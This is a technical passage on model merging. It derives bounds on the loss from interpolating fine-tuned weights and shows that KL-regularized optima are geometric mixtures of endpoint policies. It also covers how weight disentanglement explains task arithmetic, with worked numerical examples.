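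Lemma 3 gives a bound of 0.617 here, more than twice the true loss. With M = 4, the bound also covers cases where the first reward is four times as sensitive as the second to some weight, which doesn't happen in this example. The bound depends on the units of the rewards. If we halve the second reward and double its importance relative to the first, the preferences become 1/3 and 2/3. The models keep the same ranking, but the ratios of sensitivity change from 1 and 4 to 1/2 and 2. M falls to 2, and the bound, converted back to the original scale, is exactly 0.257. So before computing M, it is worth rescaling the rewards until the largest ratio η_2j / η_1j is the reciprocal of the smallest. If the curvatures are proportional, this makes M equal to 1, though Lemma 3 gives zero in that case even without rescaling, because one of the two factors in its numerator is zero.

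There is a cruder version of the bound that holds for every preference and is easier to remember. The product (b − m)(m − a) is never more than a quarter of (b − a)², and b − a is largest at w = 0.5, so

L(w) ≤ ¼ ((M − 1)/(M + 1))² P

The loss is at most 2.8% of P (the preference-weighted mean of the endpoint gaps) when M = 2, and at most 17% of P when M = 10.

Claim 1 holds in this example, as it does for any concave rewards. The midpoint scores −2 and −5, above the chord's values of −4 and −10. But claim 2 fails, and no average strictly between the endpoints is Pareto-optimal. The model (1.6, −0.2) scores −1.8 and −4.52, which beats the midpoint on both rewards, and (2.1, −0.6) scores −3.77 and −1.45, which beats the best average on both.

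### Curvatures that are not diagonal

In practice, curvature matrices have nonzero entries off the diagonal, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. Rame and colleagues note that their result still holds if a single rotation of the axes makes both matrices diagonal.

Even in that case, the optimum can lie outside the range of the endpoints in some weight. Let θ_1 = (0, 0) and θ_2 = (1, 0). Let H_1 be the identity, and let H_2 have rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). At equal preferences the optimum solves (H_1 + H_2)θ = H_2 θ_2, that is,

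2x + 0.9y = 1

0.9x + 2y = 0.9

The optimum is about (0.373, 0.282). The second weight is 0 at both endpoints, so even a merge with a separate coefficient for each weight could not produce 0.282. The best average is (0.5, 0). With both rewards zero at their maxima, the weighted objective is −0.125 at this average and −0.093 at the optimum.

The two matrices have identical diagonals, so a developer who measured only how sensitive each reward is to each weight separately would wrongly conclude that the curvatures agree and that interpolation is exact. The matrices differ along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), where H_2 has curvatures of 1.9 and 0.1 and H_1 has a curvature of 1 in both. This gives M = 10 and a bound of 0.084, while the true loss is 0.032.

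Rotation leaves the identity matrix unchanged, so a rotation by 45 degrees makes both matrices diagonal. If the curvature of the first reward in the second weight is 4 instead of 1, no rotation can do this, because H_1 is then diagonal only in the original weight axes, where H_2 is not. The optimum moves to about (0.456, 0.098), again off the segment, and the best average loses 0.011.

Lemma 3 needs a small extension to cover this pair. Changing the units of the weights doesn't change a model's rewards. If we stretch the second axis by a factor of 2, the first reward has curvature 1 in every direction, and H_2 becomes the matrix with rows (1, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.25). A rotation then makes H_2 diagonal, with entries of about 1.211 and 0.039, and leaves the first curvature unchanged. Stretching and rotating also turn averages into averages with the same λ, so the proof of Lemma 3 works in the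 new coordinates. M is the reciprocal of the smaller entry, about 25.5, which gives a bound of 0.107.

The same two operations work for any pair of positive definite matrices, so with two rewards the curvatures need not be diagonal. M must then be defined as the largest factor by which the two curvatures differ in any direction, which is the maximum over all directions v of the ratio between vᵀH_1 v and vᵀH_2 v, with the larger value on top. This M may be much larger than comparing the curvatures along individual weights suggests.

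### More than two rewards

With three rewards, the change of coordinates generally fails, because no single one need make three matrices diagonal at once. An exact formula for the loss still exists when the interpolation coefficients equal the preferences. Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, prove it for merging any number of fine-tuned models with any curvatures. Write H̄ = Σ w_i H_i for the average curvature and θ̄ = Σ w_i θ_i for the averaged model. For rewards written with a factor of ½, as in the general formula of the previous section, the result is

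J_w(θ*) − J_w(θ̄) = ½ cᵀ H̄^(-1) c, with c = Σ w_i (H_i − H̄)(θ_i − θ̄)

The formula follows from the gradient of the weighted objective at θ̄, which is Σ w_i H_i (θ_i − θ̄). The weighted average of the differences θ_i − θ̄ is zero, so subtracting H̄ from each H_i leaves the gradient unchanged and shows that it equals c. Because the objective is quadratic, the step from θ̄ to the optimum is H̄^(-1) c, and the objective increases over that step by half the product of the gradient and the step, ½ cᵀ H̄^(-1) c.

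In the example from *Bone Soups*, H̄ has diagonal entries 2 and 5 and c = (0, −3), so the loss is ½ × 9/5 = 0.9, as in the table. The vector c is a kind of covariance between curvature and position. It is zero if the curvatures are all equal or the endpoint models coincide, and it can also be zero if the differences in curvature happen to be unrelated to the differences between the models. The formula does not account for a better choice of λ, which would require replacing c with the slope at another average and minimising the result over the coefficients.

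### Endpoints that stop early and rewards that are not quadratic

All these results assume that θ_i exactly maximizes its reward. Suppose instead that each run covers only a fraction s of the way from θ_0 to θ_i, and that the rewards have equal curvature, so that M = 1 and the bound is zero. The average with λ = w is then θ_0 + s(θ*(w) − θ_0), which misses a share (1 − s)² of the improvement in the weighted objective available from θ_0. That share is 1% if the runs went 90% of the way and 25% if they went halfway. A comparison with retraining might not reveal this loss, because a retrained model that also covered a fraction s of its path would end at the same point.

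The quadratic form is also an approximation. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes finding the precise conditions under which linear averaging provably succeeds as an open theoretical challenge. These conditions are known for quadratics, so the remaining challenge is to account for what a quadratic omits.

A bound for more general rewards appears in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which averages two models that generate traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars, one trained mainly to make them dangerous and the other mainly to keep them realistic. It assumes that the curvature of reward i is at most L_i and at least m_i > 0 in every direction, everywhere in the region. For endpoints that each maximise one reward, the bound reduces to

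L(w) ≤ max((1 − w)L_1, wL_2)² ‖d‖² / (2((1 − w)m_1 + w m_2))

This bound is much weaker than Lemma 3. The derivation limits the slope of the weighted objective at an average by adding the sizes of the two rewards' slopes, although those slopes largely cancel between the endpoints. The bound holds for every λ from 0 to 1, so it also applies to using one endpoint model without interpolating. For two quadratic rewards with curvature 1 in every direction and equal preferences, the midpoint is optimal and loses nothing, but the bound is ‖d‖²/8, which is exactly the loss from using a single endpoint.

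The bound still shows that the loss shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance between the endpoints. Lu and colleagues also bound the error of the quadratic approximation, and that bound shrinks with the cube of the distance from the merged model to the endpoints. If the endpoints were half as far apart, with the same curvatures, the loss from mismatched curvature would be a quarter as large and the bound on the approximation error an eighth as large. This is a good reason to expect smaller losses from merging lightly fine-tuned models, though it doesn't predict the loss for any particular model.

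### The missing measurements of M

Calculating the loss for a language model requires M, and few measurements of it exist. The curvature matrix of a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Rame and colleagues instead infer the mismatch from how similar the rewards are. In their image-captioning experiments, interpolation compared best with retraining when the two rewards were similar, and retraining did better when one of them was METEOR, a caption metric that behaved unlike the others. They argue that dissimilar rewards have more dissimilar curvatures, and hence a larger M. They also suggest that dissimilar rewards drive the endpoints further apart, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

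M is also fragile for a large network because it is a maximum over all weights. A single weight that has almost no effect on one reward can make M enormous, even if that weight barely differs between the endpoints and contributes nothing to the loss. The variance formula does not have this problem, since each weight counts in proportion to p_j.

Lu and colleagues estimated their version of the loss, cᵀH̄^(-1)c, for image classifiers fine-tuned on eight tasks, within a small subspace built from the task vectors. Across their three networks, the estimate poorly predicted how much accuracy improved when they took curvature into account. The largest network had the highest estimate but improved least, by 0.06 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for the smallest. They attribute this to the largest network having little room left to improve.

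Crude estimates of curvature can also make a merge worse. In the same experiments, plain averaging reached 65.3% accuracy on the smallest network, while averaging with coefficients based on a separate sensitivity estimate for each weight reached 53.9%. Another merge of the same eight models kept only the main directions of each task vector and rescaled the result. It reached 82.2%, so much of the shortfall of plain averaging on these classifiers was avoidable without any knowledge of curvature, and a small M alone would not have guaranteed a good average.

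## When does a KL penalty make interpolation exact?

The quadratic results depend on curvatures that few people have measured in a language model. The KL penalty in RLHF allows a different approach because it gives the best policy for any reward a known formula. The best policy for a weighted sum of rewards is then a simple combination of the single-reward policies. The remaining question is which models produce that combination when their weights are averaged.

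### The best policy for one reward

Take a single prompt x and suppose for now that a policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. Write π_0 for the policy of the reference model. Training on reward r_i with a KL penalty of strength β maximises

J_i(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r_i(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_0(y|x))]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot change the score, so the gain from adding probability must be the same for every response. That gain is the derivative of J_i with respect to π(y|x), which is r_i − β log(π/π_0) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives

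π_i(y|x) = π_0(y|x) exp(r_i(x, y) / β) / Z_i(x)

where Z_i(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. *EXACT* (2026) derives the formula in this way and adds that the maximum is unique, because J_i is strictly concave in the probabilities. A reward advantage of β multiplies the odds of one response against another by e, about 2.7. If β is 0.1, an advantage of 1 multiplies them by e^10, about 22,000.

The formula also works backwards:

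r_i(x, y) = β log(π_i(y|x) / π_0(y|x)) + β log Z_i(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect which policy is best. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this to assign an *implicit reward* to any fine-tuned model, the reward for which that model would be exactly optimal. If training stops early or goes wrong, the implicit reward differs from the reward the developer supplied.

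### The best policy for a weighted reward

Replacing r_i with the weighted sum w_1 r_1 + … + w_N r_N in the formula gives a policy proportional to π_0 exp(Σ w_i r_i / β). Because the preferences sum to 1, π_0 is the product of the factors π_0^(w_i), and each factor can join the matching reward:

π_w(y|x) ∝ Π_i [π_0(y|x) exp(r_i(x, y) / β)]^(w_i) ∝ Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i)

The optimum is thus the *geometric mixture* of the endpoint policies, which is the product of their probabilities, each raised to its preference weight, rescaled to sum to 1. Equivalently, its log-probabilities are the preference-weighted average of theirs, up to a normalizing constant. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* and use it in a method that runs all the endpoint models side by side and combines their predictions for each token. Liang, Zhong and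 colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that the definitions of the single-reward policies do not contain the mixing coefficients. One set of endpoint models therefore serves every preference.

An example with three possible answers shows what the mixture does. The first reward scores them 1, 0 and 0.8, and the second scores them 0, 1 and 0.8. The reference model chooses each with equal probability, and β is 0.1. The third answer is a good compromise because it scores 0.8 on both rewards, while each of the others averages 0.5 across the two.

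| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Weighted objective, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.600 |
| Endpoint 1 | 88.1% | 0.004% | 11.9% | 0.462 |
| Endpoint 2 | 0.004% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.462 |
| Coin toss between the endpoints | 44.0% | 44.0% | 11.9% | 0.524 |
| Geometric mixture | 4.5% | 4.5% | 90.9% | 0.700 |

Each endpoint gives the third answer a probability of about 12%, but the mixture gives it about 91%. The third answer's log-probability is −2.13 under both endpoints, while the first answer's is −0.13 under one and −10.13 under the other, which averages to −5.13. The gap of 3 makes the third answer e³, or about 20, times as likely as the first under the mixture. Tossing a coin between the endpoints only averages their probabilities, so the third answer stays at about 12%, and at even preference the result is worse than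 the reference model.

The geometric form depends on the direction of the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues also work out the optimum for other penalties, and find that if the penalty is the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, rather than the reverse, the best policy combines the reciprocals of the endpoint probabilities instead of their logarithms.

Real training reaches these optima only approximately, but the formula predicts the results of training fairly well. Hamidieh and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on separate rewards, combined the models' log-probabilities, and compared the result with a model trained on the combined reward. The combination recovered most of the reward gain from training, and its error was often comparable to the difference between two training runs.

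### When averaging weights averages log-probabilities

Decoding from a geometric mixture requires running every endpoint model. A single network with averaged weights can replace them if averaging the weights also averages the log-probabilities. This holds if the network's output depends linearly on its weights, which is not true of networks in general.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define the *linearised model* of a network f as its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights:

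f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_0) + (θ − θ_0)ᵀ ∇f(x; θ_0)

The gradient ∇f stays fixed at its value at θ_0, so the output changes linearly with the weights. This linear approximation becomes exact as network width goes to infinity, and it often describes fine-tuning that moves the weights very little.

Now apply the same expansion to the log-probability of a whole response. Let φ(x, y) be the gradient of log π_θ(y|x) at θ_0. The expanded probabilities no longer sum to 1, so subtract a normaliser A(x, θ):

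log π_θ(y|x) = log π_0(y|x) + φ(x, y)ᵀ(θ − θ_0) − A(x, θ)

A policy of this form is *log-linear*, and the entries of φ are its *features*. The log-probability of each response is linear in the weight change, apart from a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt.

The theorem has two steps. The first concerns averaging and holds for any endpoint weights, however training produced them. Since the coefficients sum to 1, θ(λ) − θ_0 = Σ λ_i (θ_i − θ_0). Putting this into the formula gives

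log π_θ(λ)(y|x) = log π_0(y|x) + Σ λ_i φ(x, y)ᵀ(θ_i − θ_0) + constant = Σ λ_i log π_θi(y|x) + constant

where the constants depend on the prompt but not on the response. The averaged model is therefore exactly the geometric mixture of the endpoint models with coefficients λ.

In the second step, the endpoints have to be the true optima. Suppose that every reward lies in the span of the features, meaning that for some vector a_i and some number b_i(x),

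r_i(x, y) = φ(x, y)ᵀa_i + b_i(x)

The weights θ_i = θ_0 + a_i/β then give a policy proportional to π_0 exp(r_i/β), which is the optimal policy for reward i. By the first step, averaging these weights with λ = w gives the geometric mixture with coefficients w, which is the optimal policy for the weighted objective. So λ = w is exact in a log-linear model when the rewards lie in the span of the features and the objectives share the same β, reference model and prompts.

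In the three-answer case, the model has one weight per answer, equal to that answer's log-probability up to a constant. The reference weights are (0, 0, 0), and the endpoints are (10, 0, 8) and (0, 10, 8). Averaging the endpoints gives (5, 5, 8), which produces the last row of the table.

The theorem is stronger than the quadratic one in three ways. The endpoints can be any distance apart. The average beats every other policy, including those that the network cannot represent. Flat directions, which left the quadratic formulas without a unique answer, cause no problem because all the weights that are optimal for a given reward produce the same log-probabilities.

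Interpolation is exact for the penalised scores J_i, meaning that every average is Pareto-optimal for them and the optimum for any preference is the average that uses that preference as its coefficient. But the averaged model can score below the chord between the endpoints (claim 1). Suppose there are two answers, the first reward is 0 for both, and the second reward is 2 for the first answer and 0 for the second. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the first endpoint is the uniform policy and the second almost always picks the first answer. The midpoint also picks it more than 99.99% of the time. Its score on the first objective is −0.069, the same as the second endpoint's, while the chord is at −0.035.

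### What the shared settings contribute

Suppose the run on r_1 uses a penalty strength of β = 0.1 and the run on r_2 uses β = 0.2. The midpoint of the two models then has a policy proportional to π_0 exp(5r_1 + 2.5r_2). This policy is still Pareto-optimal, but it is the optimum for β = 0.133 and a preference of 1/3 on the second reward, instead of the 1/2 that the developer would expect at the midpoint.

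With a KL penalty, λ = w remains exact in the new units when the units of a reward change, unlike in the case without a penalty. For example, tripling r_2 moves θ_2 three times as far from θ_0.

If each run starts from and is tied to its own reference policy, the geometric mixture of the endpoints maximises the weighted reward minus β times the preference-weighted sum of the KL divergences to those references. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves the identity which implies this result, that a weighted sum of KL divergences from a policy to several others equals, up to a constant, the divergence to their geometric mixture.

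For rewards in the span of the features, θ_0 + a_i/β is optimal on every prompt, so the mix of prompts does not matter as long as every reward applies to all of them. It does matter if each reward applies only to its own prompts, such as mathematics problems for one and coding problems for another. A model trained on both kinds of data should follow each reward at full strength on its own prompts, but averaging the weights with λ = 1/2 halves that strength.

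*A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for merged models of this kind. Three specialists were fine-tuned from one 3-billion-parameter model for mathematics, coding and following instructions. Merging them with a coefficient of 1/3 on each task vector gave an average accuracy of 28.2% across the three areas, and a coefficient of 0.63 on each gave 32.0%. For two specialists built on another model, the equal average scored 36.8%, and coefficients of about 0.67 each scored 53.3%. In both cases the better coefficients add up to more than 1, as we would expect if plain averaging dilutes each specialist's reward, although the scores alone don't rule out other causes.

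Shi and colleagues bound the error that results when the endpoints are not trained exactly. If every endpoint's log-probability for every response is within ℓ of its correct value, the KL divergence from the resulting mixture to the true optimum is at most 2ℓ e^C, where C limits how far the endpoints are from the reference. A shorter argument removes the factor e^C. Averaging the log-probabilities keeps the error for each response within ℓ, and normalising adds at most another ℓ, so every log-probability of the mixture is within 2ℓ of the correct value. The KL divergence is an average of these differences, so it is also at most 2ℓ.

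### Do fine-tuned networks behave log-linearly?

The proof uses linearity only to show that log-probabilities add up correctly at the averaged weights, which one can test without computing gradients. Liu and colleagues added the task vectors of their three specialists to the base model, each multiplied by the same coefficient, and checked over 38 million tokens how well the specialists' log-probability changes predicted those of the merged model. At a coefficient of 0.75, the prediction explained 93.5% of the variance. At 1.5, it explained 55.7%, and the merged model's average score fell to 22.5%. Plain averaging uses 1/3, which moves the weights less than half as far as 0.75 does, so the prediction should hold there too. However, their fit allows a free slope, so a high percentage shows only that the merged model's log-probabilities changed in the predicted direction. They may have changed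 by the wrong amount, which would be equivalent to changing β.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found less favourable evidence in image classifiers based on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. They fine-tuned the classifiers and applied the same weight changes to linearised versions. The linearised versions were significantly less accurate on each task, so the fine-tuning had used nonlinear effects.

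A language model also generates text one token at a time, with a separate normaliser for each token. Shi and colleagues note that if fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer, averaging the weights averages the logits, the scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities. Even then, the theorem does not extend to whole responses, because the normalisers depend on the text so far and do not combine into one constant per prompt.

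### The weighted objective as a distance to the endpoints

The closed-form optimum also gives an exact expression for the score of any other policy. Put r_i = β log(π_i/π_0) + β log Z_i into J_i. The two π_0 terms cancel, which leaves

J_i(π) = β log Z_i − β KL(π‖π_i)

Shi and colleagues give a version of this equation, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the divergence to the optimal policy as a single measure of how well a training method has done. Multiplying by the preferences and adding up gives, since the preferences sum to 1,

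J_w(π) = constant − β Σ w_i KL(π‖π_i)

where the constant is β Σ w_i log Z_i and every term is an average over prompts. This identity holds for every policy and does not assume a log-linear model. It does assume that the π_i are the exact optima. If they are not, it still holds, with a constant of zero, for the implicit rewards of the trained models.

In the three-answer case, the constant is 0.903 and the geometric mixture has a divergence of 2.03 to each endpoint, so the identity gives 0.903 − 0.1 × 2.03 = 0.700, which matches the table.

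Maximising the weighted objective therefore means finding the policy with the smallest weighted divergence to the endpoints. Two papers on other problems, *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) and *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026), separately prove that for two policies the minimiser is their geometric mixture. Their proofs, which do not involve rewards, confirm the earlier result.

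With the equality for several reference policies, the identity simplifies to J_w(π) = J_w(π_w) − β KL(π‖π_w). Any model, averaged or retrained, therefore falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the geometric mixture π_w. If a network cannot represent the mixture, training on the weighted objective finds the policy closest in this divergence that it can represent. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) makes this point for policies that change a model's internal activations but not its weights.

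### Why equal Fisher matrices are not required

The identity connects the KL theory to the quadratic case. As a function of θ, the divergence KL(π_θ‖π_θi) is zero at θ_i, which is its minimum, so its slope there is also zero. Its matrix of second derivatives at θ_i is the *Fisher information matrix* F_i, the average of ssᵀ over responses drawn from the endpoint model, where s is the gradient of the response's log-probability. To second order, therefore,

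J_w(θ) ≈ constant − ½ Σ w_i (θ − θ_i)ᵀ βF_i (θ − θ_i)

Liu and colleagues prove this expansion for the weighted divergence. It is the quadratic case with H_i = βF_i, so "shared curvature" here means that the endpoint models have equal Fisher matrices. The earlier formula for the optimum becomes an average of the endpoints weighted by their Fisher matrices, known as Fisher merging.

Plain averaging is optimal for this approximation when the Fisher matrices are equal, but it can be exact for the true objective even when they differ, as in the log-linear model. That model's Fisher matrix is the covariance of the features under the current policy, so it changes as the policy changes. In the three-answer case, plain averaging is exact even though the matrix entry for the first answer is about 2,600 times larger at the first endpoint (0.105) than at the second (0.00004).

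The reason is that the slope of the true divergence involves a different Fisher matrix. In a log-linear model,

KL(π_θ‖π_θi) = E_θ[φᵀ(θ − θ_i)] − A(θ) + A(θ_i)

where E_θ is the average under π_θ. The derivative of A is E_θ[φ], which cancels the matching part of the first term's derivative. What remains is F(θ)(θ − θ_i), where F(θ) is the Fisher matrix at the model under evaluation. The slope of the weighted objective is then

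−β F(θ) Σ w_i (θ − θ_i)

One matrix multiplies all the differences, whatever the Fisher matrices at the endpoints are, and the slope is zero at the plain average.

The quadratic formula can do much worse than plain averaging here. Adding the same number to all three weights does not change the policy, so we can fix the third weight at zero. The endpoints are then (2, −8, 0) and (−8, 2, 0), and their average is (−3, −3, 0). The formula with H_i = βF_i gives about (2, 2, 0), because each endpoint's Fisher matrix is large only for the answer that endpoint makes most likely. The third answer gets 6% probability under the formula, compared with 91% under averaging, and the formula's weighted objective is 0.498, below the reference model's 0.600.

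This is consistent with the expansion because these endpoints are far apart, and the expansion is accurate only near the endpoints. So a large difference between the endpoints' Fisher matrices does not prove that interpolation fails.

### Rewards outside the span of the features

A reward model is a large network, and its output may not be a linear combination of the policy's features. If it isn't, training can capture only part of the reward. Averaging the weights of log-linear models still gives the geometric mixture of the endpoints, but that mixture is optimal for the endpoints' implicit rewards, which now differ from the intended ones.

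An experiment by Hamidieh and colleagues suggests that training filters rewards in a similar way. They trained 20 copies of a small language model on 20 rule-based rewards, such as formality and vocabulary diversity. The changes in the models' log-probabilities varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. The task vectors, which are the changes in weights, were nearly orthogonal, so comparing them alone would not have shown this overlap.

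A large β keeps the models close to the reference, where a Taylor expansion can show how much this costs. The expansion applies to any smooth network. Write u = θ − θ_0 and let g_i and G_i be the slope and the matrix of second derivatives of the average reward R_i at θ_0. Let F_0 be the Fisher matrix at θ_0, which must be positive definite. Then

J_i(u) ≈ constant + g_iᵀu + ½ uᵀG_i u − β [½ uᵀF_0 u + c(u)]

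where c(u) is the cubic term of the KL divergence. The curvature at θ_0 is βF_0 − G_i, using the positive sign convention. The first part is the same for every reward and grows with β. Only the second part, the reward's own curvature, varies between rewards. The cubic term looks negligible, but it has to stay, because β multiplies it. With u of order 1/β, both βc(u) and ½uᵀG_i u are of order 1/β².

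To leading order, the slope is g_i − βF_0 u. It is zero at u = a_i/β, where a_i = F_0^(-1) g_i. The vector a_i also gives the least-squares fit of the reward by the features, so for small updates training keeps the part of the reward that the features can express. Since a_i is linear in the reward, averaging with λ = w is exact at this order.

*The correction.* Let t(u) be the slope of c(u), which is quadratic in u. The full slope is g_i + G_i u − βF_0 u − βt(u), plus smaller terms. Substituting u = a_i/β + v_i/β² and collecting the terms of order 1/β gives

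F_0 v_i = G_i a_i − t(a_i)

The optimum for the weighted reward satisfies the same equation with ā = Σ w_i a_i and Ḡ = Σ w_i G_i. The averaged model therefore misses this optimum by δ/β², where

F_0 δ = Σ w_i [G_i a_i − t(a_i)] − [Ḡā − t(ā)]

*The loss.* Near the optimum the objective has curvature of about βF_0, so the loss is

½ (δ/β²)ᵀ βF_0 (δ/β²) = δᵀF_0 δ / (2β³)

To leading order, the optimum's gain over the reference model is āᵀF_0 ā / (2β). The loss from averaging falls as 1/β³, so the share of the gain lost to averaging falls as 1/β².

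The cubic term makes this agree with the log-linear theorem. In a log-linear model, G_i a_i is the average under π_0 of r_i (φᵀa_i) φ, with r_i centred on its mean for each prompt, and t(a_i) is the average of (φᵀa_i)² φ. Their difference is the average of e_i (φᵀa_i) φ, where e_i = r_i − φᵀa_i is the part of the reward that the features do not capture. If the reward lies in the span of the features, e_i is zero and the correction disappears. Without the cubic term, the expansion would predict a loss even in this case. If the log-probabilities also curve as the weights change, the curvature adds terms of the same order.

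A small example shows how quickly the loss shrinks. Three answers have equal probability under the reference model, and a single weight θ is added to the first answer's logit and subtracted from the third's. The first reward is 1 for the first answer, and the second reward is 1 for the second answer. No value of θ makes the second answer more likely than both others, so the second endpoint stays at θ = 0.

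| β | First endpoint | Average, λ = 0.5 | Optimum, w = 0.5 | Gain of optimum over reference | Loss of average | Loss as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.0017 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.010 | 0.00018 | 2% |

Each doubling of β divides the loss by about nine, close to the factor of eight that the expansion gives for large β. With a single weight, some λ other than the preference always reaches the optimum. Here the best values of λ are 0.71, 0.62 and 0.56, which approach the preference as β grows. With many weights, δ generally has a component that no average of the endpoints can cancel, so some loss remains for every λ.

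A stronger penalty makes averaging more accurate by keeping every model near the reference, but this leaves less to gain from combining them. The β required depends on the spread of the rewards, since the expansion is in powers of r_i/β. In the first example, where β = 0.1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, r_i/β can be as large as 10, so the expansion is uninformative and only the log-linear theorem explains why averaging works.

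## What does weight disentanglement guarantee?

The log-linear theorem assumes that log-probabilities change linearly with the weights. Fine-tuned networks often violate this assumption, but adding the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs to the reference model can still give a usable model. Ilharco and colleagues introduced this technique as *task arithmetic*. It multiplies each weight change, called a task vector, by a coefficient α_t before adding it. Interpolation is the case in which the coefficients sum to 1.

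Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the success of task arithmetic to a property they call weight disentanglement. This property requires the tasks to have different inputs, but it does not require linearity.

### Each task vector acts only on its own inputs

Let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t, and suppose that no input belongs to two tasks. A network f is weight disentangled for the task vectors τ_1, …, τ_T if, for all coefficients in some range,

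f(x; θ_0 + Σ α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ_0 + α_i τ_i) when x is in D_i

f(x; θ_0 + Σ α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ_0) when x is in none of the sets

For example, if one task is recognising cars and another is reading traffic signs, the merged model gives the same output as the car model on a photograph of a car. The output may depend on each α_i τ_i in any way, including nonlinearly. The property also doesn't imply good performance, since the merged model can reproduce the outputs of a fine-tuned model that performs poorly on its own task.

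To measure how far a network departs from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define the *disentanglement error* of two task vectors:

ξ(α_1, α_2) = Σ_t E_(x from task t) [dist(f(x; θ_0 + α_t τ_t), f(x; θ_0 + α_1 τ_1 + α_2 τ_2))]

Here dist is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree, so the error runs from 0 to 2. The error was computed for CLIP image classifiers on a 20 × 20 grid of coefficients between −3 and 3, with 2,048 test images per dataset. It was small near the pre-trained weights and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1.

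This version of the error misses changes in confidence that leave the top class the same. It also leaves out inputs that belong to neither task, although the definition covers them. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (Jin, Hou and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the KL divergence as the distance, which suits language models better because they output probabilities.

### Why linearity is not enough

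In a linearised model, whose outputs are linear in the weight change, adding two task vectors gives

f(x; θ_0 + α_1 τ_1 + α_2 τ_2) = f(x; θ_0) + α_1 τ_1ᵀ∇f(x; θ_0) + α_2 τ_2ᵀ∇f(x; θ_0)

For an input x from the first task, disentanglement requires the last term to vanish for every α_2, so

τ_2ᵀ∇f(x; θ_0) = 0 for every x in D_1

and the same must hold with the tasks swapped. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, prove that for two tasks this condition is equivalent to disentanglement on the tasks' own inputs. Linearity makes the effects of the two vectors add up, but it does nothing to keep each effect on its own inputs.

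Neither linearity nor weight disentanglement implies the other. The three-answer model from the KL section is linear, but it is far from disentangled because its weights are the same for every prompt and each task vector changes every answer the model gives. A network that outputs the cube of one weight on cars and the cube of another on traffic signs isn't linear, but it is perfectly disentangled if each run changes only the weight for its own task.

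Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use the *neural tangent kernel*, k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_0)ᵀ∇f(x′; θ_0), to explain when a linearised model satisfies the extra condition. The kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output on x. Fine-tuning a linearised model on a task changes its output on x by a weighted sum of k(x_n, x) over the training examples x_n. If the kernel is zero between the inputs of two tasks, training on one doesn't change the model's outputs on the other.

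A weaker condition also prevents task vectors from interfering. A kernel splits into *eigenfunctions*, basic patterns over the inputs, and linearised training can only produce combinations of them. The condition is that each task needs only patterns that are zero outside its own inputs. It is also necessary when the patterns that are nonzero on a task's inputs are linearly independent there. For data spread evenly around a ring, the patterns of an untrained fully connected network are sines and cosines, which are not confined to any part of the ring, so task arithmetic fails.

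Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the idea on a CLIP model trained on satellite images, with photographs of cars as the control. The patterns the model used were much stronger on the satellite images than on the cars. The separation was much poorer in randomly initialised networks. But the kernel describes only linearised models, and they conclude that it cannot fully account for task arithmetic in ordinary ones.

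### Fine-tuning the linearised model

In their main experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compared three ways of merging. They fine-tuned CLIP classifiers of three sizes on eight datasets, including cars, textures, traffic signs and handwritten digits, for 2,000 steps each. They then multiplied the eight task vectors by a single coefficient between 0 and 1, chosen on held-out data, and added them to the pre-trained model.

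For the smallest classifier, merging task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 71.4%, up from 48.4% before any fine-tuning. Applying the same task vectors to the linearised model had already lowered accuracy on the single tasks, and merging them there gave 57.1%. Fine-tuning the linearised model itself gave a merged accuracy of 76.5%. For the largest classifier, merged accuracy was 85.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 88.5% with linearised fine-tuning.

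Subtracting a task vector should remove a model's ability to do that task and change nothing else. For the smallest classifier, accuracy on the target task after subtraction was 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 10.9% with linearised fine-tuning. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control, was almost the same (60.7% and 60.8%). However, a linearised model takes two to three times as long to run.

Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest network from random weights, it averaged 48.5% on the single tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) notes that researchers do not yet understand how the training data and the training algorithm influence disentanglement.

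### Cheaper ways to get disentanglement

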